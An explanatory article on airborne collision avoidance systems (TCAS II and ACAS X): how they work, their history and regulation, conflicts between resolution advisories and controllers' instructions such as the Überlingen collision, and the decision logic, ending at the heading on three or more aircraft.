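# Aircraft collision avoidance systems and conflicts between their advice and controllers' instructions

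## How aircraft are kept apart and what a collision avoidance system adds

A collision avoidance system on board an aircraft detects other aircraft nearby and warns the pilots when one of them may hit theirs. Most airliners carry TCAS II, the second version of the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It tracks other aircraft by radio and, when a collision may be 15 to 35 seconds away, tells the crew to climb, descend, level off or hold a vertical speed. It works independently of air traffic control, the service whose controllers direct aircraft from the ground. This makes it useful when a controller has made a mistake, but it also means a pilot can hear the controller say "descend" while a synthetic voice in the cockpit says "climb". On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS II. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing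 71 people.

This class of equipment is known internationally as ACAS, for airborne collision avoidance system. TCAS II is by far the most common form, and its intended successor, ACAS X, is beginning to receive approval. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, reports in its *ACAS Guide* (2025) that at least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS II. Suchy (2024), in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial*, gives about 30,000, including some 14,000 American business jets and 6,000 American commercial aircraft.

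### The layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, describes collision prevention as a series of layers. Work on the outermost layer begins before takeoff. Planners design airspace and routes to keep streams of traffic apart horizontally and vertically, and flow managers limit how many aircraft reach a controller at one time.

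Some conflicts remain, and controllers resolve these one by one. They watch the traffic, usually on radar, and issue clearances, which are permissions to fly a given route at a given altitude. They must keep every pair of aircraft at least a set distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. Aircraft at neighbouring levels are commonly 1,000 feet apart. These separation minima include a large margin, so two aircraft can breach them without coming close to a collision. Near airports, controllers can also use visual separation, in which a pilot who sees the other aircraft, or a tower controller who sees both, takes responsibility for keeping them apart.

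Short-term conflict alert (STCA) is ground-based software that is meant to alert the controller when separation is failing. It projects radar tracks forward, typically by no more than about two minutes, and flags any pair of aircraft that is breaching the separation minima or about to. Looking further ahead would mostly add false alarms, because aircraft turn and level off. STCA does not suggest a solution, so the controller has to assess the situation, choose an instruction and transmit it, and the pilot has to read it back and act on it.

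TCAS II comes next, and EUROCONTROL calls it a "last resort safety net". Under ICAO's rules, controllers must give the same service to aircraft with and without it, and may not rely on it when they space traffic. If a controller allowed smaller gaps because both aircraft carried TCAS II, the added risk would offset the protection it is meant to add.

The next defence is "see and avoid", in which pilots watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them. EUROCONTROL lists only providence after it. A pilot who sees another aircraft may still fail to avoid it, and EUROCONTROL gives several reasons. The pilot may see the aircraft too late or misjudge its motion, or the other aircraft may manoeuvre in a way that defeats the avoiding action. These limits still contribute to fatal collisions. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at Washington, killing 67 people. The US National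 Transportation Safety Board's report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists pilots' extensive use of visual separation and the inherent limits of see-and-avoid among the safety issues.

### Transponders and ADS-B

Controllers' radar and TCAS II both depend on the transponder, an aircraft radio that replies to interrogation signals. A ground radar or another aircraft's TCAS II transmits an interrogation on 1030 MHz, and the transponder replies on 1090 MHz. A Mode A reply contains an identity code, and a Mode C reply contains the altitude. Each Mode S transponder has its own 24-bit address, so a radar or TCAS II unit can interrogate one aircraft at a time. TCAS II requires a Mode S transponder, which can also carry messages between aircraft.

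TCAS II calculates the distance to the other aircraft from the delay between interrogation and reply, and finds its bearing with a directional antenna. The reply itself contains the altitude, which is measured against a fixed standard pressure, so it does not matter if the two crews have set their altimeters differently. Distance and altitude are accurate, but the bearing shown on the cockpit display can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, which is why TCAS II orders only vertical manoeuvres. According to *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance for operators, an aircraft converging at a right angle can appear on the display to be converging at 45 degrees.

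TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. An aircraft whose transponder replies without an altitude can trigger a warning but never an order to manoeuvre, and it triggers neither when the aircraft carrying TCAS II is above 15,500 feet. If an aircraft's transponder fails, its TCAS II goes into standby and the aircraft disappears from the displays of others. A transponder that reports a wrong altitude is worse in one respect, because altitude reports are the one source of data that STCA and TCAS II share, so the error reaches the controller and the other cockpit at the same time.

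Automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast, or ADS-B, needs no interrogation. An aircraft with ADS-B Out regularly broadcasts its position, which it takes from satellite navigation, and ADS-B In receives such broadcasts from other aircraft. The two are separate installations, so an aircraft with only ADS-B Out is visible to others, but its crew gets no traffic information from ADS-B. ADS-B positions are more accurate than TCAS bearings and can be received from well beyond TCAS range.

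To reduce radio congestion, some TCAS II units track distant aircraft mainly by their ADS-B broadcasts and interrogate them more often as they come closer. The units must still actively interrogate a transponder that reports altitude before they can order a manoeuvre. ACAS X takes the same precaution, which EUROCONTROL explains as a defence against jammed, falsified or inaccurate satellite positions. Some cockpit receivers give spoken traffic warnings from ADS-B alone, but they do not order manoeuvres.

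### What the crew sees, hears and does

TCAS I, the simpler system, shows nearby traffic, nominally out to five nautical miles, and warns of aircraft that come too close, but leaves the pilot to decide on any manoeuvre. Some smaller aircraft in the United States carry it, but Europe has never required it. TCAS II also tells the pilot how to manoeuvre. European rules require TCAS II or ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, on civil aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg at take-off or are authorised to carry more than 19 passengers.

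The traffic display shows the crew's own aircraft as a small symbol and other tracked aircraft as diamonds. A diamond is filled in if the aircraft is within six nautical miles horizontally and 1,200 feet vertically. A number beside each diamond gives the height difference in hundreds of feet, so "+09" means 900 feet above, and an arrow appears if the aircraft is climbing or descending at more than 500 feet per minute.

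When another aircraft becomes a possible threat, typically 20 to 48 seconds before the two would be closest, the system issues a traffic advisory (TA). The other aircraft's symbol turns into a yellow or amber circle and a voice says "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the aircraft and prepare for an order, but they do not manoeuvre or report the TA to the controller. Many TAs occur while the aircraft are properly separated, and a pilot who turned or climbed in response could create the conflict that the controller had prevented.

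A resolution advisory (RA) is an order, despite its name, and typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. The other aircraft's symbol becomes a red square, and a voice says "Climb, climb", "Descend, descend" or "Level off, level off". The instruments mark the vertical speeds to fly in green and those to avoid in red, or show the same guidance as pitch angles. In most aircraft the pilot disconnects the autopilot and begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, with an acceleration of 0.25 g. The usual target for a climb or descent is 1,500 feet per minute, which at 250 knots requires a pitch change of only about four degrees from level flight. Some RAs only forbid certain vertical speeds and require no change of path.

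The system recalculates every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the RA. A stronger or reversed RA leaves the pilot two and a half seconds to react. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take priority over RAs, and the system withholds all RAs close to the ground.

If both aircraft carry TCAS II and each identifies the other as a threat, their transponders exchange messages so that their RAs are opposite. This is usually called coordination, but EUROCONTROL points out that the systems do not negotiate. The first system to select a direction transmits a restriction, such as "do not pass above", and the second selects an RA that fits it. In EUROCONTROL's monitoring, only one of the two aircraft received an RA in 80 per cent of cases and both did in 16 per cent; in the remaining 4 per cent the other aircraft had no TCAS. A climbing aircraft, for example, tends to receive its RA before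 the level aircraft above it, and if its pilot responds promptly, the level aircraft does not need one.

A crew whose RA takes them away from their clearance tells the controller "TCAS RA" as soon as they have time. Under the ICAO procedures that EUROCONTROL sets out, the controller answers "Roger" and does not try to change the flight path of either aircraft. The FAA's wording is looser, and controllers may keep issuing instructions that do not conflict with the RA procedure. Under both sets of procedures, the controller is no longer responsible for separating the deviating aircraft.

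Once the danger has passed, the voice says "Clear of conflict". The crew returns to the clearance and tells the controller, who takes responsibility for separation again. An RA can also disappear without this announcement, for instance because the system has lost track of the other aircraft. In that case, the risk of collision may still exist.

### Why the two orders can conflict

The controller and TCAS II are trying to prevent the same collision with different information. EUROCONTROL's comparison of the ground alarm with the cockpit system shows how different:

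| | STCA on the ground | TCAS II in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between updates | 4 to 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Altitude data | Reports in steps of 25 or 100 feet | Own altitude to 1 foot; the other aircraft's in steps of 25 or 100 feet |
| Bearing | Good | Potentially poor |
| Result | A warning to the controller | A vertical manoeuvre for the pilot |
| Remaining steps | Controller's decision, radio call, read-back, pilot's response | Pilot's response |

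An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute loses 25 feet every second, or 100 to 250 feet in the 4 to 10 seconds between radar updates. TCAS II is designed to provide a vertical gap of only 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. When one aircraft is passing through the other's level, a controller working from the last update may be wrong about which is higher. The instruction that looks right on the screen is then the opposite of the one TCAS II selects.

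A separate problem is that TCAS II receives no information about clearances or the altitude set in the autopilot, so it cannot take a pilot's intentions into account. Faster radar would not fix this. Suppose an aircraft is descending fast towards a level 1,000 feet above another aircraft, as its controller has instructed. The controller expects it to level off, but TCAS II projects the descent onwards and may issue an RA. According to EUROCONTROL, the separation minima were still intact when the RA began in more than two-thirds of cases in Europe, so the controller often has no reason to suspect that the crew has received one.

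In a real emergency, the controller's instruction and the TCAS II resolution advisory (RA) tend to reach the pilot together. The controller's short-term conflict alert (STCA) should sound at least 30 seconds before the first RA, but after a sudden manoeuvre it may sound much later, occasionally after the RA. A controller who reacts to a late alert is therefore choosing an instruction in the same few seconds as TCAS II selects an RA, and the ordinary equipment does not link the two choices. The controller usually learns of an RA only when a pilot reports it, which is when the pilot is busiest. Some countries display RAs automatically on the controller's screen (RA downlink), but the display can lag by several seconds, and by then the RA may have changed.

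A pilot who hears an instruction that contradicts an RA may assume that the controller knows about the RA and has a better solution. Current rules require the pilot to follow the RA. If one crew goes against its RA while the other complies, both aircraft may climb or both may descend, and EUROCONTROL warns that the resulting risk can be greater than if neither had carried the system. To reduce this risk, EUROCONTROL advises controllers who see two aircraft dangerously close, and have heard no RA report, to order turns instead of climbs or descents. A turn does not contradict an RA's vertical instruction, although a pilot already following an RA may be unable to turn at the same time.

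### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence help show whether this arrangement works, but none is sufficient alone. Accident and incident investigators combine radar, flight recorders and interviews, and can establish who heard what and when, but they study a few unusual events. Mathematical analysis can prove that the logic behaves in a certain way in every encounter that meets stated assumptions, but real pilots and aircraft may not meet them. Simulation covers encounters too rare to observe. Researchers generate large numbers of realistic encounters and compare the outcomes with and without the system, though the results depend on how they assume pilots will respond. Experiments with pilots and controllers test that response directly, but on small groups who know that they are in a simulator. Flight and radar records show what crews do in service, with flight data giving the more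 accurate timing, but nearly all of these events would have ended safely anyway. Counts of actual collisions measure the outcome the system is meant to prevent, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Katz (2025) plots the worldwide rate since 1970 as a ten-year moving average, on a scale that ends at 0.1 collisions per million flight hours. Because there are so few collisions, and radar, procedures and traffic all changed over the same decades, the counts alone cannot isolate the contribution of TCAS II.

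## From early research to the law of 1987

In 1955, only 2 of the 20 en-route air traffic control centres in the United States used radar, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989), a study written for Congress. Most airline and military flights at the time operated under visual flight rules, which rely on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft.

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, the airline industry began its first concerted effort to develop a cockpit collision avoidance system. Airlines did not begin flying one in full-time service until June 1990. The delay was partly technical, but airlines also had little incentive to buy first, because the early designs were worth very little to the first airline that bought one.

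### Measuring danger by time

A year after the accident, John Morrel of the electronics firm Bendix Radio set out the physical problem in *Physical Aspects of Collision Avoidance* (Morrel, 1957). He argued that aviation needed both air traffic control and an airborne system, and that a device which only warned of nearby traffic would not be safe enough. The pilot also had to know which manoeuvre would work. A manoeuvre can never increase the miss distance by more than it moves the aircraft off its path, and the increase may be much smaller unless the pilot has about 30 seconds or more to escape.

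Morrel concluded that in nearly all cases an earlier manoeuvre helps more than a harder one. Under constant acceleration, displacement grows with the square of time. Doubling the time available therefore quadruples the displacement, while doubling the acceleration only doubles it.

The FAA, which spells the name Morrell, credits him with the idea of measuring danger by the time left before a collision instead of by distance. Williams (2004), in *Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explains the difference with two pairs of aircraft. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each, five nautical miles apart, will meet in 20 seconds, while two jets flying one behind the other at the same speed, two miles apart, will not collide. An alarm that sounded at a fixed distance could not warn the first pair in time without also sounding for the second.

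### Why the first systems did not spread

Morrel would have preferred a system that could detect another aircraft without its help, but judged this infeasible for basic physical reasons. The alternative was a cooperative system, in which both aircraft carry equipment. Developers in the late 1950s and early 1960s still put much of their effort into passive and non-cooperating designs, which proved impractical. One difficulty was that the two aircraft needed a reliable radio link to coordinate their manoeuvres.

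By the late 1960s several manufacturers had built cooperative systems. The FAA only monitored the industry's work until congressional hearings on collisions led it to start its own programme in 1971. Over the next four years it evaluated three systems. They worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that in the dense traffic around airports the systems would produce so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop trusting them.

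They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. If one aircraft in ten carried such a device, it would protect its owner against only a tenth of the traffic, and both aircraft would carry it in only one of every hundred random encounters. The first buyers would have paid the full price for very little protection, so every airline had a reason to wait for the others. Meanwhile, ground control was improving, with stricter rules for the airspace around busy airports and computers that alerted controllers to conflicts, which weakened the case for a separate airborne system.

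### Using the transponders already on board

The solution was to use equipment that most of the fleet already had. Airliners, military aircraft and many private aircraft carried transponders for ground radar. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), these began to supply altitude as well as identity from the 1970s. The Beacon Collision Avoidance System (BCAS), first demonstrated in 1974, interrogated those transponders from the air.

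With this approach, if one aircraft in ten carried BCAS and every aircraft had an altitude-reporting transponder, at least one aircraft would have protection in 19 of every 100 encounters, instead of 1 in 100. More important for a buyer, the system would work against all of that traffic from the first day. Welch (1983), in a report on the design of TCAS, gives this immediate protection as the main advantage of relying on transponders.

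In 1974, according to *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007), the FAA divided the work between two research organisations. Lincoln Laboratory, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the tracking of other aircraft, and the MITRE Corporation developed the logic that chose the manoeuvre. The Mode S transponder, then under development, offered the radio link that earlier designs had lacked.

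The self-contained versions of BCAS caused too much radio interference in dense traffic. Solving that problem required expensive ground equipment.

The FAA stepped up its work after a light aircraft and an airliner collided over San Diego in 1978. In June 1981 its administrator, J. Lynn Helms, announced that the agency would develop an improved version of BCAS under the name TCAS. TCAS had to work in heavy traffic without ground equipment and remain compatible with existing air traffic control. Its designers planned for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, the highest density they expected over the next 20 years.

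Helms promised to "crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run". From November 1981 to March 1982, Piedmont Airlines flew prototype equipment on two Boeing 727s in scheduled service, with the displays out of the pilots' sight. Another collision had made the matter urgent by the time of a second trial in March 1987. Piedmont's pilots could then see and use the display for the first time, but only in visual conditions.

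### Cerritos and the statute

The NTSB investigates American accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Between 1967 and 1987 it sent the FAA 116 recommendations on preventing midair collisions, 11 of which called for a system in the cockpit. In 1969 it asked for low-cost equipment for all civil aircraft, and in 1971 it asked for a system for airliners and larger private aircraft.

On 31 August 1986 an Aeroméxico DC-9 and a single-engine Piper collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, and 82 people died. In a letter the following year, the NTSB wrote that the controller's radar equipment was deliberately set to suppress transponder signals from aircraft flying under visual rules, so the Piper would have appeared as a single character. Investigators could not establish whether a direct radar echo would have appeared with it. When it wrote the letter, the NTSB was investigating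 three other midair collisions.

In August 1987 the FAA proposed to require TCAS on passenger aircraft, and Congress made the main requirement law before the agency had finished its rule. The Airport and Airway Safety and Capacity Expansion Act of 30 December 1987, Public Law 100-223, gave the FAA 18 months to finish certifying TCAS II. Operators then had 30 months, until 30 December 1991, to install it on every aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats. The requirement also covered foreign aircraft in American airspace.

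In the same statute, Congress told the FAA to extend the requirement for altitude-reporting transponders. TCAS II depends on the other aircraft's altitude reports, so installing it on airliners alone would have left them less well protected near light aircraft that didn't report altitude. A rule of June 1988 applied the extended requirement around busy airports and above 10,000 feet.

The FAA (1989) published its final TCAS rule on 10 January, and the rule took effect on 9 February. About half of the 70 comments on the proposal were objections to the timetable, but the FAA had no power under the statute to change the date for large aircraft. It relaxed the requirement for aircraft with 20 to 30 seats, allowing them to carry the simpler TCAS I instead.

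### The objections

The airlines objected mostly to the schedule. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that each aircraft would need 500 to 1,000 hours of labour and about five days on the ground. Large jets went in for heavy maintenance about once every four years, but production equipment would not arrive until late 1989, leaving only two years to install it. Airlines would therefore have to take about half their aircraft out of scheduled service just for the installation, and the industry would need around 1,000 extra technicians. The same technicians also had to install windshear warning systems and look after ageing aircraft, so rushing the work might have made flying less safe in other respects.

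No one knew how the system would behave once it was common, either. No more than two airliners with TCAS II had ever flown at the same time. Airlines had good reason to delay delivery until designers had corrected any faults, and under their plans the equipped share of the fleet could have risen from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent within a year. A serious fault might have appeared only after every airline had paid for the equipment.

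False alarms were a second worry, and the trials gave it some support. Piedmont's crews received more alerts than expected, although they welcomed the help in finding traffic. United Airlines, which tested the system on two aircraft in 1988, reported that its pilots "felt naked without" it afterwards. The airline also asked for changes to the logic to prevent disruptive and unnecessary advisories.

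The nearest precedent supported both sides. In December 1974 the FAA had given airlines one year to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Too many false alarms made pilots trust it less, and the FAA had to extend the deadline by six months. Yet the rate at which crews flew serviceable airliners into the ground fell sharply.

Some specialists doubted that the system would reduce collisions. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, describes a dispute that ran from 1987 to 1989. In its studies, MITRE had predicted a large reduction in risk but conceded that TCAS II would occasionally cause a collision. Other analysts ran the system's logic on real encounters from radar recordings and got results that seemed to contradict MITRE's. In one result, the risk with the system was four times the risk without it. Carpenter discounts that figure, apparently because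 the analysts had counted aircraft that passed as much as 400 feet and two nautical miles apart.

Designers changed the logic in the meantime, and ICAO's expert panel came to agree that it would reduce the risk significantly. The panel relied on results obtained by assuming that pilots would follow their resolution advisories (RAs) promptly, so it could not tell from them what would happen if a controller told the pilot to do something else.

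Controllers stood to lose the most authority, because a pilot who obeys an RA may leave an assigned altitude without permission and enter airspace that the controller is using for someone else. Carpenter writes that the concept tended to be unpopular with air traffic control providers, and that it was always either "dead" or extremely urgent, depending on how recently aircraft had collided. The FAA responded with an analysis of radar data, in which 90 per cent of RAs required a vertical displacement of less than 300 feet. It therefore thought one aircraft's RA was unlikely to disturb another aircraft.

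This proved too optimistic. Once many airliners carried the system, the FAA found that pilots often moved much more than 300 feet and that TCAS was adversely affecting controllers. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1989 that such effects would remain unknown until many aircraft had the equipment, and had called for air traffic control staff to take a much larger part in the programme.

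Widespread use also exposed a problem that trials with one or two aircraft could hardly have found. Carpenter reports that, in certain geometries, two equipped aircraft were coming close together about once a month because one pilot followed the RA and the other followed the controller. Theoretical analysis then showed that the same thing could happen even when both pilots obeyed. This seems to have made people take the problem seriously, since the earlier cases could easily be blamed on disobedience. The United States required a revised version of the software, issued in 1993, partly to correct the problem. Specialists therefore knew of the pattern that led to the Überlingen collision about nine years before it happened.

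### How the deadline moved

The Office of Technology Assessment judged the technology ready but wanted a staged introduction. It proposed equipping 15 to 30 per cent of the fleet during 1990, studying how pilots and controllers coped, and equipping the rest by the end of 1992 or during 1993. It argued that extending the deadline without that first stage would only postpone the benefit and punish the manufacturers that had invested early.

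The U.S. Congress largely accepted this in *Public Law 101-236* (1989), which allowed an extension of up to two years and required the FAA to consider coordinating the work with the installation of windshear equipment. The law also provided for an evaluation in service, according to *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) Transition Program*. In April 1990 the FAA set a phased schedule, which the NTSB (1993) supported. The final date became 30 December 1993, a change the FAA (1994) attributes to numerous objections from operators and others.

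### Requirements outside the United States

Foreign airlines had objected to the American law because they wanted to wait for international standards, which ICAO expected to adopt in 1990. Critics also argued that the United States might have breached Article 37 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which commits states to seek uniform rules. But the law applied to foreign airlines' aircraft whenever they flew to the United States. Long-range airliners therefore carried TCAS II into European and Asian airspace before authorities there required it, and some airlines later chose to equip their short-haul fleets too.

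ICAO moved more slowly than it had planned. In November 1989 it issued its draft standards only as guidelines for a period of evaluation, and its panel did not recommend formal standards until 1993. In June 1997, after a 1996 collision over India, ICAO proposed a worldwide requirement. Europe had already approved its own in 1995. Carpenter singles out the European requirement as a product of deliberate planning, since other authorities had usually acted only after a collision.

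The European and ICAO rules were based on an aircraft's weight as well as its number of seats, so they covered cargo aircraft, which the American statute of 1987 had left out. A subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives later took up a petition from pilots at the parcel carrier UPS to include them. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44716* sets out the requirement Congress eventually passed for cargo aircraft, with a deadline close to ICAO's.

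| Requirement | Aircraft covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States, passenger | More than 30 seats | 30 December 1991, later 30 December 1993 |
| Europe, first stage | Over 15,000 kg or more than 30 seats | 1 January 2000 |
| United States, cargo | Over 15,000 kg | 31 December 2002, with up to two years' extension |
| ICAO, first stage | Over 15,000 kg or more than 30 seats | 1 January 2003 |
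| Europe and ICAO, second stage | Over 5,700 kg or more than 19 seats | 1 January 2005 |

ICAO's standards specified how the equipment had to behave, so units from different manufacturers could coordinate their RAs anywhere in the world. Training was less uniform. ICAO circulated guidelines to its member states, and many aviation authorities based their own requirements on the FAA's documents. Pilots had generally learned to obey controllers, and they now depended on national rules and company manuals for guidance on when an RA should take priority. After 2000, crews from different countries were flying in European airspace with the same equipment under differing instructions.

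## How the system decides: the logic and what mathematical analysis shows

TCAS II applies fixed rules to a few measured quantities, so the same inputs always produce the same order. All four manufacturers use the same rules, version 7.1, which date from 2008. The main steps are simple, but they have so many special cases that EUROCONTROL considers the system's exact behaviour in a live encounter difficult to predict.

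### From a radio reply to a threat

TCAS II works through its rules about once a second. The software uses successive transponder replies to estimate how fast the other aircraft is getting closer and how fast it is climbing or descending. Aircraft report their altitude in steps of 25 or 100 feet, and the software calculates vertical speed from the time an aircraft takes to pass through successive steps. The 25-foot steps allow better tracking and therefore better orders, but about a quarter of the aircraft detected by radar still report in 100-foot steps.

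The software then applies Morrel's idea of measuring danger by time. Engineers call the time left before closest approach tau. In its simplest form, tau is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed.

This simple form fails when one aircraft slowly drifts towards another. If the closing speed is only 20 knots, tau does not fall to 35 seconds until the aircraft are about 1,200 feet apart, and a slight turn at that distance would leave no time to react. The designers therefore subtract a correction from the distance before dividing:

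corrected tau = (r − D²/r) / v

Here r is the distance, v is the closing speed and D is a safety distance that depends on altitude. When r falls to D, the corrected tau is zero, so the test is met however slowly the aircraft are closing. With D at 1.1 nautical miles, the value used at cruising altitudes, the drifting aircraft meets the test for a resolution advisory (RA) at 1.2 miles. For two aircraft closing head-on at 900 knots, the correction only moves the alert from 8.75 to 8.9 miles.

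An aircraft that passes the distance test must also pass an altitude test. It does so if it is already close in height, or if the two aircraft will reach the same height within a set time. EUROCONTROL lists the thresholds:

| Altitude of own aircraft | Tau for a traffic advisory | Tau for an RA | Safety distance D for an RA | Height difference that counts as close for an RA | Vertical gap the RA aims for |
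|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | No RA | – | – | – |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 0.20 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 0.35 NM | 600 ft | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 0.55 NM | 600 ft | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 0.80 NM | 600 ft | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 700 ft | 600 ft |
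| Above 42,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 1.10 NM | 800 ft | 700 ft |

Longer warning times give more protection but also more unnecessary alerts, and these values are the designers' compromise.

Two refinements reduce the unnecessary alerts. If the aircraft carrying TCAS II is flying level, the software uses a shorter limit for the time to equal height (above 20,000 feet, 25 seconds instead of 35). This gives an aircraft climbing towards it more time to level off, which is why the climbing aircraft usually receives its RA first. The second refinement is a filter for aircraft that will pass to one side. The software calculates tau as if every converging aircraft were on a collision course, so it also estimates how far apart the two will pass horizontally and withholds the RA if the distance is large enough. It stops using the filter as soon as it detects either aircraft manoeuvring, because the estimate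 is then unreliable. The filter is the only part of the decision that uses the other aircraft's bearing.

### Choosing a direction and a strength

Once both tests are met, the software predicts the result of a climb and of a descent. In each case it assumes the standard response, in which the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. It normally selects the direction that gives the larger vertical gap at closest approach.

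The main exception is crossing, where one aircraft has to pass through the other's altitude. If the aircraft can achieve the required gap without crossing, the software selects the non-crossing direction, even when crossing would give a larger gap. It also delays a crossing order while the aircraft are still well separated in height, in case one of them levels off. Crossing orders are rare. In a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, EUROCONTROL counted 3 among 1,242 initial RAs.

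The software then selects the weakest order that still achieves the required gap, to disturb the flight as little as possible. An aircraft climbing towards another may only need to stop climbing. Earlier versions could tell a pilot to reduce a climb to, say, 1,000 feet per minute, and some pilots responded by climbing faster. Version 7.1 replaced these milder orders with a single one, "Level off", which is sometimes stronger than necessary but harder to misread. "Level off" made up 64 per cent of the initial RAs in the European data.

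If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the first system to select a direction normally restricts the second. Occasionally both systems select the same direction, such as a climb, in the same second. The aircraft with the lower 24-bit transponder address then keeps its order, and the other aircraft's system reverses its own, which it can do on the next one-second cycle. The two systems could in principle share all their measurements and calculate the best pair of manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues explain that letting one aircraft lead and the other follow gives a slightly worse solution in theory, but needs less computation and communication.

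### A head-on encounter in numbers

Suppose two airliners are flying level towards each other at 450 knots each. One is at 33,000 feet and the other, through an error, is at 33,200 feet. They are closing at a quarter of a nautical mile per second.

The traffic advisory comes when the two aircraft are about 12 miles apart. At about 9 miles, with 35 seconds left, they meet both tests for an RA. The lower aircraft's software predicts that the standard response will move it about 710 feet. Descending would produce a gap of about 910 feet, while climbing would take it through the other aircraft's altitude and leave only about 510 feet, so the software selects a descent. Only forbidding a climb would leave the gap at 200 feet, well short of the required 600, so it orders "Descend, descend". The same calculation leads the upper aircraft's system to order a climb.

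If both pilots respond as the designers assume, the encounter continues roughly as follows:

| Seconds to passing | Distance apart | Event | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 NM | "Traffic, traffic" in both cockpits | 200 ft |
| 35 | 9 NM | "Descend, descend" in one, "Climb, climb" in the other | 200 ft |
| 30 | 7.5 NM | Both pilots begin to manoeuvre | 200 ft |
| 20 | 5 NM | The gap exceeds 600 ft and both systems order "Level off, level off" | 620 ft |
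| 12 | 3 NM | Both aircraft are level again, after another five-second reaction | 950 ft |
| 0 | 0 NM | The aircraft pass, and "Clear of conflict" follows | 950 ft |

The arrangement can work even if one pilot does nothing. If the upper aircraft stays level, the lower one still opens a gap of 600 feet about 12 seconds before they pass.

The system works much less well when a pilot manoeuvres the wrong way. If the upper aircraft also descends at 1,500 feet per minute, perhaps because a controller has told its crew to, the gap stays at 200 feet. The software can strengthen the lower aircraft's order to "Increase descent", which calls for 2,500 feet per minute. If that order came 20 seconds before the aircraft passed and the pilot reacted within two and a half seconds, the gap would grow to about 480 feet. Alternatively, the software can reverse the order to a climb, which makes the other pilot's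 descent the correct manoeuvre.

TCAS II can strengthen an order immediately, but it waits at least five seconds before reversing one in response to changed geometry, and ten seconds before weakening one. When both aircraft are equipped, only the system with the lower address may start such a reversal, and only once per encounter. Version 7.0 was the first to allow reversals between two equipped aircraft, but it could fail to order one when both were climbing or both descending. Version 7.1 corrects this fault. The European data include only five reversals and two increased climbs or descents for the whole year, so there is little in-service experience of how these features perform.

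### ACAS X: calculating the rules instead of writing them

According to Katz and colleagues, the rules of TCAS II are hard to improve because changing one can alter both the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict. The designers of ACAS X specified how bad each outcome would be and had a computer work out the best advisory for every situation in advance, rather than writing rules for each situation themselves.

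They describe an encounter as a Markov decision process. This is a model of a series of decisions in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. In the airliner version, ACAS Xa, five quantities define a situation:

- the height difference between the aircraft
- the vertical speed of the aircraft carrying the system
- the vertical speed of the other aircraft
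- the time until they lose horizontal separation
- the advisory already in force.

The fourth quantity stands in for the whole horizontal geometry, which keeps the number of situations manageable.

The model treats the other aircraft's vertical acceleration as random, with small accelerations more likely than large ones. It also treats the pilot's reaction time as random, whereas TCAS II assumes a fixed five seconds. It assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, so an alert is worthwhile only when it reduces the collision risk enough to outweigh its penalty.

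The computer then finds the value of every advisory in every situation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of collision. At time zero the outcome is known. One step earlier, the value of an advisory is its immediate reward, which is negative when there is a cost, plus the average value of the situations that could follow, weighted by their probabilities:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

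In this equation, s is the present situation, a is the advisory, s′ is a possible next situation, P is its probability, and the maximum is the value of the best advisory available in s′. The computer repeats the calculation, one step further back each time, until the table is complete.

The resulting behaviour can look odd. When a collision is so close that neither a climb nor a descent can prevent it, the best action in the table is to do nothing, because an alert would add a penalty without any benefit. If two level aircraft are still far apart but at nearly the same height, it may be best to wait until it is clearer which will be higher when they meet.

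In flight, the system only looks up the values. Because its measurements are imperfect, it assigns probabilities to several possible situations, such as 70 per cent to one and 30 per cent to another. It then averages each advisory's values, weighted by these probabilities, and selects the advisory with the highest average. It also applies penalties for circumstances outside the table, such as a descent near the ground or an advisory that conflicts with a message from the other aircraft. EUROCONTROL reports that, in a simulation based on recorded American radar tracks, the system's alerts came on average within three seconds of those from TCAS II. They tended to come earlier in dangerous encounters and later in harmless ones.

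ACAS Xa contains a fixed table of numbers, does not learn in flight, and always gives the same output for the same input. The NTSB's report on the Washington collision describes ACAS X as based on machine learning. This is defensible in a broad sense, because a computer derives the decisions from a statistical model, and Katz and colleagues link the origins of the approach to advances in machine learning. But the description could mislead readers who take "machine learning" to mean training on examples.

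### Three or more aircraft

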